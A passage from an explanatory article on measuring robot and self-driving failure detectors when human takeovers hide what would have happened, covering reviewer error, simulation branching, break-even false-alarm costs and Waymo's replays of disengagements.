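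In later rounds, the robot works unwatched until the detector alerts a person. The detector uses a learned model to simulate 200 possible ten-step futures. It sends an alert if the simulated states look unfamiliar or if the classifier predicts failure at five of the last ten steps. The person then decides whether to take over. If they don't, the robot finishes its rollout. After each round, the engineers retrain the policy and the detector on all the data so far.

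The "failure" label therefore marks the moment when an operator lost confidence, and nobody finds out whether the robot would have failed. In later rounds, the rule can also miss failures that happen while nobody is watching. These produce no takeover, so all the states in those rollouts count as normal unless someone removes them. Liu and colleagues describe no step for removing them, and retraining on such rollouts would teach the classifier to ignore the failures it had missed.

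On two simulated and two real tasks, the robot and its operator together succeeded in 83–100% of rollouts in the third round, compared with 58–88% for an earlier system called ThriftyDAgger. In a separate test of the detector, a person supervised every rollout, and the time steps that the person marked as failing were compared with those that the detector marked. Their overlap is the number of steps that both marked divided by the number that at least one marked. For example, if each marks ten steps and four are the same, the overlap is 4/16, or 0.25. The detector's overlap with the person was between 0.21 and 0.32, depending on the task, compared with 0.04 to 0.20 for the other detectors.

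Like the *ValueFormer* results, these figures measure agreement with an operator, not accuracy. Only one person took part in each task, so the detector may have learned that person's habits, and Liu and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other operators.

The expert's first movements after a takeover also give some evidence about the robot. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses them to adjust an alarm threshold. At an alarm, an expert takes control and finishes the task. During the expert's first few movements, the policy keeps predicting what it would have done from the same camera images. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last motion, the system treats the alarm as late and lowers the threshold. If the expert doesn't, and the policy's predictions match the expert's movements, the system treats the alarm as early and raises the threshold by the same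 factor. Otherwise the threshold does not change.

The threshold therefore settles where takeovers that begin with a reversal are as common as takeovers that begin with a match. This adjusts when alarms go off but doesn't test whether they are right, since a policy may reach for a cable just as an expert would and still fail to plug it in. Rollouts without a takeover don't change the threshold, so the 20 missed failures in the running example would never lower it.

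The method is meant to collect useful training data, and the timing of a takeover affects how useful the data is. In a simulated drawer task, the researchers trained copies of one policy on the same number of expert actions, but with takeovers at different fixed times. Copies trained on immediate takeovers succeeded in 42% of rollouts, compared with 78% for takeovers at step 80. When the expert takes over immediately, much of the demonstration covers things the robot can already do. The full method produced the best policy in 13 of 15 simulated comparisons, but a program played the expert in all of them, so they don't show how well a late alarm can be detected from a person's movements.

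A person can also end a run without taking control. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, show someone many runs of a policy and ask them to end any that look unsafe. The last state of each ended run becomes a flagged state, and the detector raises an alarm when the robot comes close enough to any of these states. To set the distance limit, the researchers measure how far each flagged state is from its nearest flagged neighbour and apply the conformal recipe to these distances, with a tolerated miss rate $\epsilon$ in place of $\alpha$. With 30 flagged states and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the limit is the 28th smallest distance. On average, the detector then misses at most 10% of the runs that the person would have ended.

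Calibration on successes offers no such guarantee, but the guarantee here covers only the rollouts the person would flag. Suppose that in the running example the person would flag 90 of the 100 failing rollouts and 60 of the successful ones. The detector may still miss 15 of those 150. If all 15 were failing, and the detector also missed the 10 failures the person wouldn't have flagged, its recall would be 75%.

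In one experiment, a simulated drone had to fly through a gate. One of the researchers watched replays of 200 flights and ended 45 that seemed unlikely to get through. Over 20 random splits of the data, the detector's average miss rate stayed below $\epsilon$. Since the flights were simulated, Feldman and colleagues could have let the flagged ones finish and counted the wrong flags, but they measured misses only against the researcher's flags. Another experiment used real outcomes, namely collisions with obstacles that the drone's controller didn't know about. The controller had crashed in 52% of its earlier flights. With a detector set to $\epsilon = 0.2$ and flights ending at an alarm, the drone had no collisions in 50 test flights.

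Feldman and colleagues also suggest a way to check whether annotators apply different standards. Engineers build one detector from each person's flags and test whether it catches the expected share of the cases the other person flagged. If it doesn't, they can keep both detectors and respond when either one raises a flag. The check shows whether two people disagree, but not which of them is right.

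### Verdicts at the alarm

In *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020) describe a system that halts a simulated robot arm at an alarm and asks a person whether the arm will fail. The person takes over if they answer yes, and the robot carries on if they answer no.

The alarm goes off when a classifier has judged the robot's behaviour unlike an expert's for a certain number of steps in a row, initially 20, or two seconds. Each "no" adds one step to that number, and a "yes" leaves it unchanged. If the person has to step in without an alarm, the number falls by three, because the researchers consider a miss worse than a false alarm. The number therefore levels off when there are, in the person's judgement, three false alarms for every miss. In the running example, 45 false alarms would add 45 steps and 20 misses would subtract 60, so the detector would become more sensitive.

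In this system, the person's "no" can be checked because the robot keeps running, but a "yes" stops the robot, so no one sees whether it would have failed. Ablett and colleagues tested the detector by letting 200 rollouts per task run to the end, and it did better than chance in most cases. They didn't test the person's verdicts this way.

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several robots share human operators. Its detector measures how far a rollout has strayed from the closest demonstration, and its threshold is the $(100-\delta)$th percentile of the scores of successful rollouts. The value of $\delta$ starts at 10, falls by 2.5 when the detector misses a failure, and rises by 2.5 when the detector raises an alarm on a robot that is "operating normally".

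As written, this rule moves the threshold the wrong way. A missed failure would raise it from the 90th to the 92.5th percentile and make another miss more likely, so the researchers presumably meant the reverse. The steps are also so large that four reductions in a row take $\delta$ to 0, where the threshold equals the highest score of any successful rollout.

Yu and colleagues don't specify who decides that a flagged robot was operating normally. The system also records a rollout as a success if it lasts as long as the longest demonstration without an alarm, so a missed failure can end up among the successes used to set the threshold unless somebody notices it. The detector's balanced accuracy averaged nearly 95% across four real tasks, with 30 rollouts per task in each round. But Yu and colleagues don't explain how they scored rollouts that an operator took over, so this figure may partly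 reflect operators' opinions.

### Why a verdict can be wrong

People often step in before they are sure the robot will fail, because waiting too long may mean a broken glass and a needless takeover wastes only a few seconds. Feldman and colleagues accept this and note that their detector will be as cautious as the annotator. An operator may want that caution in an alarm, but it makes the person's flags a poor measure of how often the robot would have failed.

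The alarm may also influence the reviewer's verdict. In FIRE, the person knows before answering that the system has predicted a failure, and someone who is unsure may agree with it. None of these robot studies measured the size of this effect. Engineers could reduce it by mixing in clips of unflagged rollouts, cut at similar moments, and not telling reviewers which clips had an alarm. Because the outcomes of the unflagged rollouts are known, engineers could also use them to get a first estimate of the reviewers' error, although unflagged rollouts are probably easier to judge.

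A reviewer watching a recording can see the robot wobble but not what would have happened next, because the robot's own attempt ends at the stop. Showing the operator's takeover as well adds some evidence, such as how much the operator had to correct, but it may mislead the reviewer, since a dramatic rescue can make failure look more certain than it was.

Even a perfect reviewer can't always be right when the policy behaves partly at random. Suppose every flagged rollout had a 64% chance of failing. A reviewer who knew this and had to answer yes or no would say "it would have failed" every time, and the detector's precision would appear to be 100%. If the engineers asked for a probability instead, the answers would average 64%.

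Suppose reviewers call 20% of true alarms false and 20% of false alarms true. In the running example, they label 64 of the 80 true alarms and 9 of the 45 false ones as true. That is 73 of the 125 alarms, so precision appears to be 58% instead of 64%. The table compares this with reviewers who tend to call alarms true and reviewers who tend to call them false.

| | True alarms called false | False alarms called true | Apparent precision | Apparent recall | Apparent false-alarm rate |
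|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors | 20% | 20% | 58% | 78% | 5.7% |
| Siding with the alarm | 5% | 50% | 79% | 83% | 3.0% |
| Siding with the robot | 50% | 5% | 34% | 68% | 8.8% |
| No errors | 0% | 0% | 64% | 80% | 5.0% |

Equal error rates pull the apparent precision towards 50%, so a detector with a true precision below 50% looks better than it is. With the same reviewers, a detector with a true precision of 25% would appear to have a precision of 35%.

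### When experts judged outcomes that treatment had hidden

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest to show what happens when a model learns from such opinions. Nobody could know whether 1,429 of the patients would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 and the other 562 had organ failure or another cardiac arrest.

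Three to five experts read a summary of each of these cases. They estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if treatment had continued, using seven categories from "no chance" to "more likely than not". Most answers were in the lowest two categories, which cover chances of up to 1%. For some patients, the experts disagreed about whether the chance was above 1%, a level that matters in decisions about life support. The researchers analysed those patients separately.

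They then trained neural networks that gave different amounts of weight to the experts' estimates. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better.

| Weight on experts' estimates | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, hidden outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
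| Moderate | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The AUC, which depends only on ranking, barely changes, but the probabilities change a lot. Among patients with known outcomes, 68% recovered, and predicting 68% for all of them would give a Brier score of 0.218. Both networks that learned from the experts did worse than that. These two networks also counted each known poor outcome 8 or 32 times in training, so the experts' estimates weren't the only cause. A decision-tree model that used the experts' average as its training target for the hidden cases had a Brier score of 0.173 and an average gap of 0.164.

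The study can't show which model was most accurate on the cases with hidden outcomes. A model trained only on known outcomes may be too optimistic about patients whom doctors stopped treating, but the experts may share the pessimism that led those doctors to stop. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the estimates as expert beliefs and report results for known and hidden outcomes separately. Robot engineers who retrain a detector on reviewers' verdicts should do the same, because better agreement with the reviewers can otherwise hide worse predictions on rollouts that finished.

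### Checking reviewers against robots that ran on

Engineers can test their reviewers by letting some flagged robots continue, whereas hospitals can't keep treating randomly chosen patients just to test their experts. Suppose the engineers let 25 of the 125 flagged rollouts, chosen at random, continue. They cut all 125 recordings at the alarm so that reviewers can't tell which robots continued, and ask the reviewers whether each robot would have failed. They then compare the answers for the 25 with the actual outcomes.

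With error rates of 20%, typically 16 of the 25 would fail and reviewers would recognize 13 of those, but they would also wrongly predict failure for 2 of the 9 that succeeded. That makes 15 predicted failures, an undercount of 1 in 25, or 4 percentage points. Adding this to the 58% from all 125 verdicts gives 62%, close to the true 64%. This is the doubly robust estimator again, with the verdict as the guess, so it is right on average however bad the reviewers are.

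The reviewers' verdicts reduce the random error only slightly, from a standard error of 0.10 for the 25 outcomes alone to 0.09. Replacing each verdict with the failure rate among alarms given that verdict helps more. The robot would fail after 88% of the alarms that reviewers call true (64 of 73) and 31% of those they call false (16 of 52). Using these rates as guesses lowers the standard error to 0.08, and 18 continued rollouts would then give the same accuracy as 25 without reviewers. The engineers would have to estimate the two rates from the continued rollouts, which loses some of the gain.

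If the engineers know the reviewers' error rates, they can also correct later verdicts without letting any more robots continue. Let $r$ be the share of alarms that reviewers call true, $a$ the share of true alarms they call false, and $b$ the share of false alarms they call true. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r - b}{1 - a - b},$$

which gives $(0.584 - 0.2)/0.6 = 0.64$ in the example. But 25 rollouts are too few to determine $a$ and $b$. With 3 wrong verdicts on 16 failures, the 95% interval for $a$ is 4% to 46%. It takes about 100 continued failures to estimate $a$ to within 8 points. The correction also assumes that reviewers go on making the same mistakes, which may not be true after a change of task or staff.

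Engineers can observe some outcomes without random selection by copying FIRE and letting the robot continue whenever the person says it will succeed. In the example, the person says this at 52 alarms, and the robot fails at 16 of them. The other 73 outcomes stay hidden, so precision could be anywhere from 13% to 71%. If engineers also let the robot continue at a random one in five of the 73, about 15 more rollouts would finish and 13 would fail, for a total of 29 failures. The standard error of the precision estimate would then be about 0.06, compared with 0.07 for purely random continuation with the same number of failures.

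None of this works for alarms that always require the robot to stop. Engineers could measure the reviewers' error on foam blocks and assume the same error for glasses, but reviewers are probably more cautious when something can break.

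## Replaying the moment of the alarm in simulation

When a real robot must always stop at an alarm, flagged rollouts never finish, so engineers can't check reviewers' verdicts against the outcomes. In a simulator, failures do no real damage, and engineers can save the complete state at the alarm, restore it, and run the rollout forward as often as they like, helping the robot in some runs and leaving it alone in others. Researchers call this counterfactual branching. The original rollout is the trunk, and each run from a saved state is a branch.

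In a simulator, engineers can count true and false alarms by ignoring the alarms and letting every rollout finish. Each rollout gives only one outcome, so to estimate $q$, the chance of failure from the alarm onward, they run many branches from that point. Branches with and without an intervention also start from the same state, so any consistent difference between them comes from the intervention.

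### Restoring the state

A saved state has to include more than object positions. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes snapshots of a two-dimensional physics simulator that also record velocities, active contacts and how long each contact has lasted. Many of its tasks define success as sustained contact, so resetting the contact timers during a restore would change the result for a reason unrelated to the experiment.

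A learned policy also has its own state, such as any movements from its last chunk that the robot hasn't carried out yet. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues save states only between chunks, every 8 or 10 steps, when the policy is about to plan again.

It also matters whether a branch repeats the trunk's chance events. *CG-World* (2026), a dataset and protocol for learned simulators, distinguishes between a branch that changes the action from the same starting state and a "strict counterfactual", which also keeps the outside circumstances of the recorded run. Branches with fresh random numbers estimate $q$. A strict counterfactual would give $Y(\text{continue})$ for one particular rollout. But when a real robot is stopped, the random events it would have met by continuing never happen, so nobody can replay them, and simulation can at most estimate $q$.

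Simulation branches can test advice as well as alarms. In *MAGMA-GEN* (2026), a method for teaching robots to recover from failures, a coach proposes a better action at the point where an attempt went wrong. Because the coach can be mistaken, the system restores the simulator to that point, carries out the proposed action and lets the policy continue until the stage succeeds or fails. Engineers could use the same method to check a reviewer's claim that a stopped robot would have failed.

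### Two responses from the same state

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used branching to evaluate failure detectors. They ran two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$, on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and on LIBERO-Plus, which adds disturbances such as sensor noise. Of 1,562 trunk rollouts, 262 failed. The researchers restored 10,083 saved states and ran 128,340 branches from them.

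In some branches the policy continued. In others the robot first went through a fixed recovery script. It froze for 8 steps, lowered and opened the gripper if it had been gripping, pulled back, paused, and returned control to the policy. Steps in both kinds of branch counted toward the original limit, so a branch that started at step 100 had 120 steps left. Small random errors in the arm's movements made the branches differ from one another.

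The researchers first ran 4 branches per state for each response, and 16 where the success rate was close to one half. Since 4 runs can easily make a hopeless state look recoverable, they used a cautious estimate of the success rate, the lower quartile of a Bayesian posterior, and called a state recoverable if the estimate reached 0.5. Two successes in 4 give an estimate of 0.35, and 3 in 4 give 0.58. With 16 branches, a state needs 10 successes to count as recoverable.

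The researchers also checked that restored states behaved like the originals. In all 3,000 replays, the arm's joints followed the recorded path exactly. A stricter test with the random errors turned off revealed mismatched observations in branches of tasks with sensor noise, so the researchers fixed the mismatch and reran those branches. They then ran 32 branches of each response from every saved state in 20 failures. The verdict changed for 15 of the 1,120 state-response pairs, but none of the 20 failures switched between recoverable and unrecoverable.

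OpenVLA-OFT failed on 66 of 481 LIBERO-Plus tasks. In 14 of these failures, continuing from at least one saved state had a clearly better than even chance of success, and the last such state typically came early, around step 44 of 220. In the other 52, continuing never had such a chance, so an alarm at almost any point would have been right. When the recovery script was also an option, the number of recoverable failures rose from 14 to 34.

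That leaves 20 failures where the robot would probably have failed alone but the script could have saved it, and 32 where neither response worked reliably. Both kinds count equally as true alarms in recall. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found no such gain with $\pi_{0.5}$, where 25 of 55 failures were recoverable under either response. In rollouts they deliberately made harder with large movement errors, the script did worse than continuing, with 43 of 51 failures recoverable instead of 50.

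### When a stop costs more than it saves

Whether the robot would have failed and whether stopping it helped are separate questions. In the simplest case, the robot stops at an alarm, resets, and starts the task again. The stop saves the time the robot would have wasted if it was going to fail anyway, but adds a reset and another attempt if it was going to succeed.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues turn this into a break-even false-alarm rate. Let a reset cost 1 and each step of the robot's time cost $c$. A share $p$ of rollouts would fail, and the detector flags a share $d$ of those at step $t_d$ on average. Without the stop, they would run until step $T_f$. The saving per attempt is therefore

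$$p\,d\,c\,(T_f - t_d).$$

There is no saving on the reset, because the failed rollout would have needed one too.

A share $1-p$ of rollouts would succeed, and the detector flags a share $f$ of those, at step $t_{fa}$ on average. Each would otherwise have finished at step $T_s$. The stop saves the remaining steps but adds a reset and a fresh start, whose expected cost until the task is done is $C$. The loss per attempt is

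$$(1-p)\,f\,\big[\,1 + c\,(t_{fa} - T_s) + C\,\big].$$

Setting the two equal and solving for $f$ gives the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping pays:

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T_f - t_d)}{1 + c\,(t_{fa} - T_s) + C}.$$

The researchers set $c$ so that a typical success costs a tenth of a reset. For OpenVLA-OFT that is 0.1 divided by 97 steps, or about 0.00103 per step. They tested a simple detector that raises an alarm when the gripper hasn't moved for a while. It flagged 87.9% of failures, on average at step 133, so each flagged failure saved 87 steps, worth 0.09 resets. A false alarm came at step 62 in a rollout that would have finished at step 116, and a fresh start cost 0.297, so each false alarm cost $1 - 0.056 + 0.297 = 1.24$ resets, about 14 times what a true alarm saved. Since 13.7% of rollouts failed,

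$$f^* = \frac{0.137}{0.863}\times\frac{0.879 \times 0.09}{1.24} \approx 1.01\%.$$

The detector's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%. In 1,000 attempts, its 121 true alarms would save about as much time as 11 resets take, while its 63 false alarms would lose about as much time as 78 resets take.

| | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that fail | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Failures flagged | 87.9% | 51.9% |
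| Steps saved per flagged failure | 87 | 91 |
| Break-even false-alarm rate | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Measured false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |
| Break-even rate for a perfect detector | 2.8–3.3% | 2.0–2.4% |

The last row is for a detector that flags every failure at the first step. Even that detector would need a false-alarm rate below the 5% that robotics papers commonly aim for.

The paper describes the formula as computable from ordinary execution logs. This is true of the paper's own logs, in which alarms had no effect and every rollout ran to its end. If a robot stops at every alarm, its log shows how many alarms sounded and when, but it can't separate $d$ from $f$ or $t_d$ from $t_{fa}$. The log also can't supply $p$, $T_s$ and $C$, because they depend on how the stopped rollouts would have ended. So once the formula is used to justify stopping, new logs no longer provide the inputs needed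 to compute it.

In the running example, with the OpenVLA-OFT times, stopping at 125 alarms saves time only if at least 117 of them are true, a precision of about 93%. We can't tell from the log alone how many are true, but the 25 randomly continued rollouts gave a 95% interval for precision of 45% to 83%. That interval lies entirely below 93%, so the stops waste time.

The answer also depends heavily on how much damage a failure does. Suppose each failure did damage equivalent to one extra reset and the alarm always came early enough to prevent it. The highest acceptable false-alarm rate would rise to about 11%, the break-even precision would fall to about 56%, and it would be worth stopping the robot when a detector with 64% precision raised an alarm.

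### True alarms that prevent nothing

*Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion about hospital warnings that trigger treatment. It starts from records in which no warning went off, so every outcome is what happened without the intervention. The true alarms in these records are the patients the model would have flagged who went on to have the bad outcome, and their number is the most that the warnings could prevent. If treatment multiplies every patient's risk by the same factor $\rho$, the number prevented is $1-\rho$ times the number of true alarms, so the model with more true alarms is better even if $\rho$ is unknown.

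This ranking can fail if the effect of treatment varies. Schuler and colleagues imagine two models with identical recall, one of which finds patients who are too ill to respond. Similarly, suppose that out of the same 100 robot failures, one detector flags 60 jammed drawers and 20 wobbling grips, and another flags 10 drawers and 40 grips. The first has 80% recall and the second has 50%. If the operator can steady any grip but can't free a drawer, the operator can prevent 20 failures with the first detector and 40 with the second.

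Scoring a rollout continuously adds another difficulty, because intervening at the first alarm changes the rest of the rollout. Some hospital studies mark the prediction for each hour of a patient's record as correct or incorrect and total the results. Schuler and colleagues argue that these totals don't estimate anything useful, since the hours after the first alarm would have gone differently if someone had responded. Counting only the first alarm in each record gives a valid upper limit on what the warnings could prevent.

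Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared detectors on several sets of simulated robot rollouts using five measures of accuracy and timing, and the detectors passed 61 of 75 comparisons. But none of the 15 cost comparisons showed that stopping at the alarms had a lower cost than never stopping. A timer that stopped every unfinished rollout at step 168, regardless of what the robot was doing, raised the cost by 0.004 resets per completed task compared with never stopping, while the detector in the worked case raised it by 0.084.

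Stopping did help in some of the rollouts with large movement errors, where failures were more common. A version of the *SAFE* detector saved 0.043 resets per completed task in a set where 34% of rollouts failed. Responding to alarms with the recovery script instead of a reset also reduced the losses by a factor of 3 to 13, but never produced a clear gain on the main tasks.

### What the simulated results depend on

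Because all 262 failures were timeouts, a score that only counts how long a rollout has lasted separates failures from successes perfectly, with a measured AUC of 1.000. The detector in the worked case had an AUC of 0.979 over whole rollouts but 0.637 over only the early part of each task. How a state is classified also depends on the deadline. When a branch got a fresh allowance of time instead of whatever the trunk had left, 29 of 55 $\pi_{0.5}$ failures changed category. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran that comparison before correcting the sensor-noise fault, so the exact number is doubtful, but the deadline probably does affect the classification.

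The researchers also chose the size of the random errors. OpenVLA-OFT always responds the same way to the same images, so without added errors a branch that continues from a failed trunk just repeats the failure. They confirmed this on 61 failures, none of which succeeded by continuing. The finding that 14 of 66 were recoverable by continuing therefore depends on the added errors, and nobody has measured whether a real arm's errors are similar. The result for the recovery script depends less on them, because the script still worked in 31 of those 61 failures with no added errors.

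For an alarm on a real robot, the hardest step is recreating the scene in simulation. A simulator can copy its own state exactly, but a camera can't measure a towel's friction or how firmly two fingertips hold a nut, and these may determine whether a loose grasp holds. One partial answer would be to run the simulation from many scenes that all fit the recording but differ in weights, frictions and positions, and report the range of failure rates. The range would be widest for delicate grasps, where an alarm is also hardest to judge by eye.

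### Self-driving cars after a takeover

Companies that test self-driving cars have replayed real interventions for years. In Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, researchers at Waymo cover 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator who could take over at any time. For each takeover they simulated what the car would have done over the next few seconds:

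1. They gave the driving software the car's position, speed and sensor recordings up to the takeover and computed the path it would have taken. They used the version that was running at the time, because later versions had learned from these same events.
2. They compared that path with the recorded paths of other road users.
3. If the paths overlapped, they replaced the other road user's recorded movements with a model of how people brake and swerve, and checked again for contact.

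The third step is necessary because other people react to what the car does. If the software would have slowed for a pedestrian but the operator took over and kept going, the driver behind had no reason to brake. Replaying that driver's recorded movements in simulation would produce a rear-end collision that probably wouldn't have happened on the road.

When the takeovers were simulated without the operator stepping in, 27 of them, less than 0.1%, ended in contact. The cars were also in 20 real contacts. In 2 of those, the simulated crash without the operator was worse than the real one, so Schwall and colleagues count them as simulated and report 18 actual and 29 simulated events. Five of the eight most severe were simulated. A log of real contacts alone would have missed 27 of the 47 events.

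The count is accurate only if the simulation is right about the takeovers it clears. If 27 is less than 0.1% of takeovers, there were more than 27,000 of them. Wrongly clearing one in 1,000 would hide at least 27 more contacts, at least doubling the count. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation can err in both directions. A real driver might have avoided a simulated crash, or been distracted and caused one that the simulation missed. The researchers' models of other drivers give a single response to each situation, and they suggest probabilistic models would be better. In one case they assumed a driver going the wrong way at night wouldn't react, because the driver seemed impaired or exhausted.

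Most of these takeovers had nothing to do with safety, so the 99.9% figure is weak evidence about an operator's judgement in an emergency. Better evidence comes from earlier simulations that Google ran of 69 safety-related takeovers by its test drivers. Electrek reports that the car would have hit something in 13 of them, including a traffic cone in two. If engineers had labelled all 69 as prevented collisions, about four in five labels would have been wrong, though a takeover may have been sensible even when no collision would have followed.

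Regulators have had trouble with raw takeover counts too. The California DMV, which licenses test cars in the state, proposed replacing its takeover reports with measures such as system failures and traffic violations. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* cites "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations" as a problem. The department adopted a comprehensive update of its rules in April 2026, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

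Companies still use simulated outcomes when approving new software. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo applies. One compares a predicted collision rate, based on both real and simulated collisions, with that of human drivers. Zoox, which runs robotaxis, replays its fleet's recordings through its latest software and also searches for dangerous invented scenarios, according to the company's own account in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026). Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that the framework reflects Zoox's own assumptions and is not an independent certification.

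These companies can at least check their predictions against driving with nobody at the wheel, where no operator in the car can hide an outcome by taking over. Zoox told Axios that it regularly compares its calculated risks with its robotaxis' record, which had reached 3 million miles. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) also describes staged tests on closed courses to check the simulator's assumptions, and concludes that neither simulation nor real driving is enough on its own.

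A robot arm is harder to replay than a car. A car's path over the next few seconds is fairly predictable from its speed and steering, and the main uncertainty is what other people do. A flagged arm may have half a minute of work left, and small errors in each simulated contact with an object can build up. An engineer could shorten the replay by asking only whether the robot would have dropped a cup within two seconds, but would then not learn whether it would have recovered.

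### Learned world models

Instead of reconstructing the scene by hand, engineers can use a world model, a neural network trained on recordings to predict what the sensors would show after a given movement. Waymo (2026) describes a world model that is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and produces camera images and laser-scanner distance readings. Engineers can start from a recorded drive and change the car's actions, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. When the new route strays too far from the original, methods that rebuild the scene from recorded images fail because the cameras never captured what was there, but a world model fills in the missing parts.

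A simulation that fills in missing details can look realistic and still predict the wrong outcome. Waymo's announcement shows examples of realistic drives but doesn't compare predicted outcomes with actual ones. For a robot, the model has to predict correctly whether a loose grasp will slip, and a convincing video of a cup staying in the gripper isn't evidence that it can.

If engineers let a random subset of flagged robots continue, they could measure the model's error. In the running example, they would start the model from the state at each of the 25 continued alarms, without giving it any later data, and compare its predictions with the 16 failures and 9 successes. They could then use the predictions for all 125 alarms as the guesses in a doubly robust estimate, which corrects the average error of those guesses.

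The model used to check the alarms should also be separate from the one that raises them. The detector by Liu, Dass and colleagues, for example, bases its alarms on simulated futures. If engineers replayed those alarms in the same learned model, the replays would tend to fail for the same reasons that set off the alarms, and a false alarm caused by an error in how the model simulates a towel would look correct.
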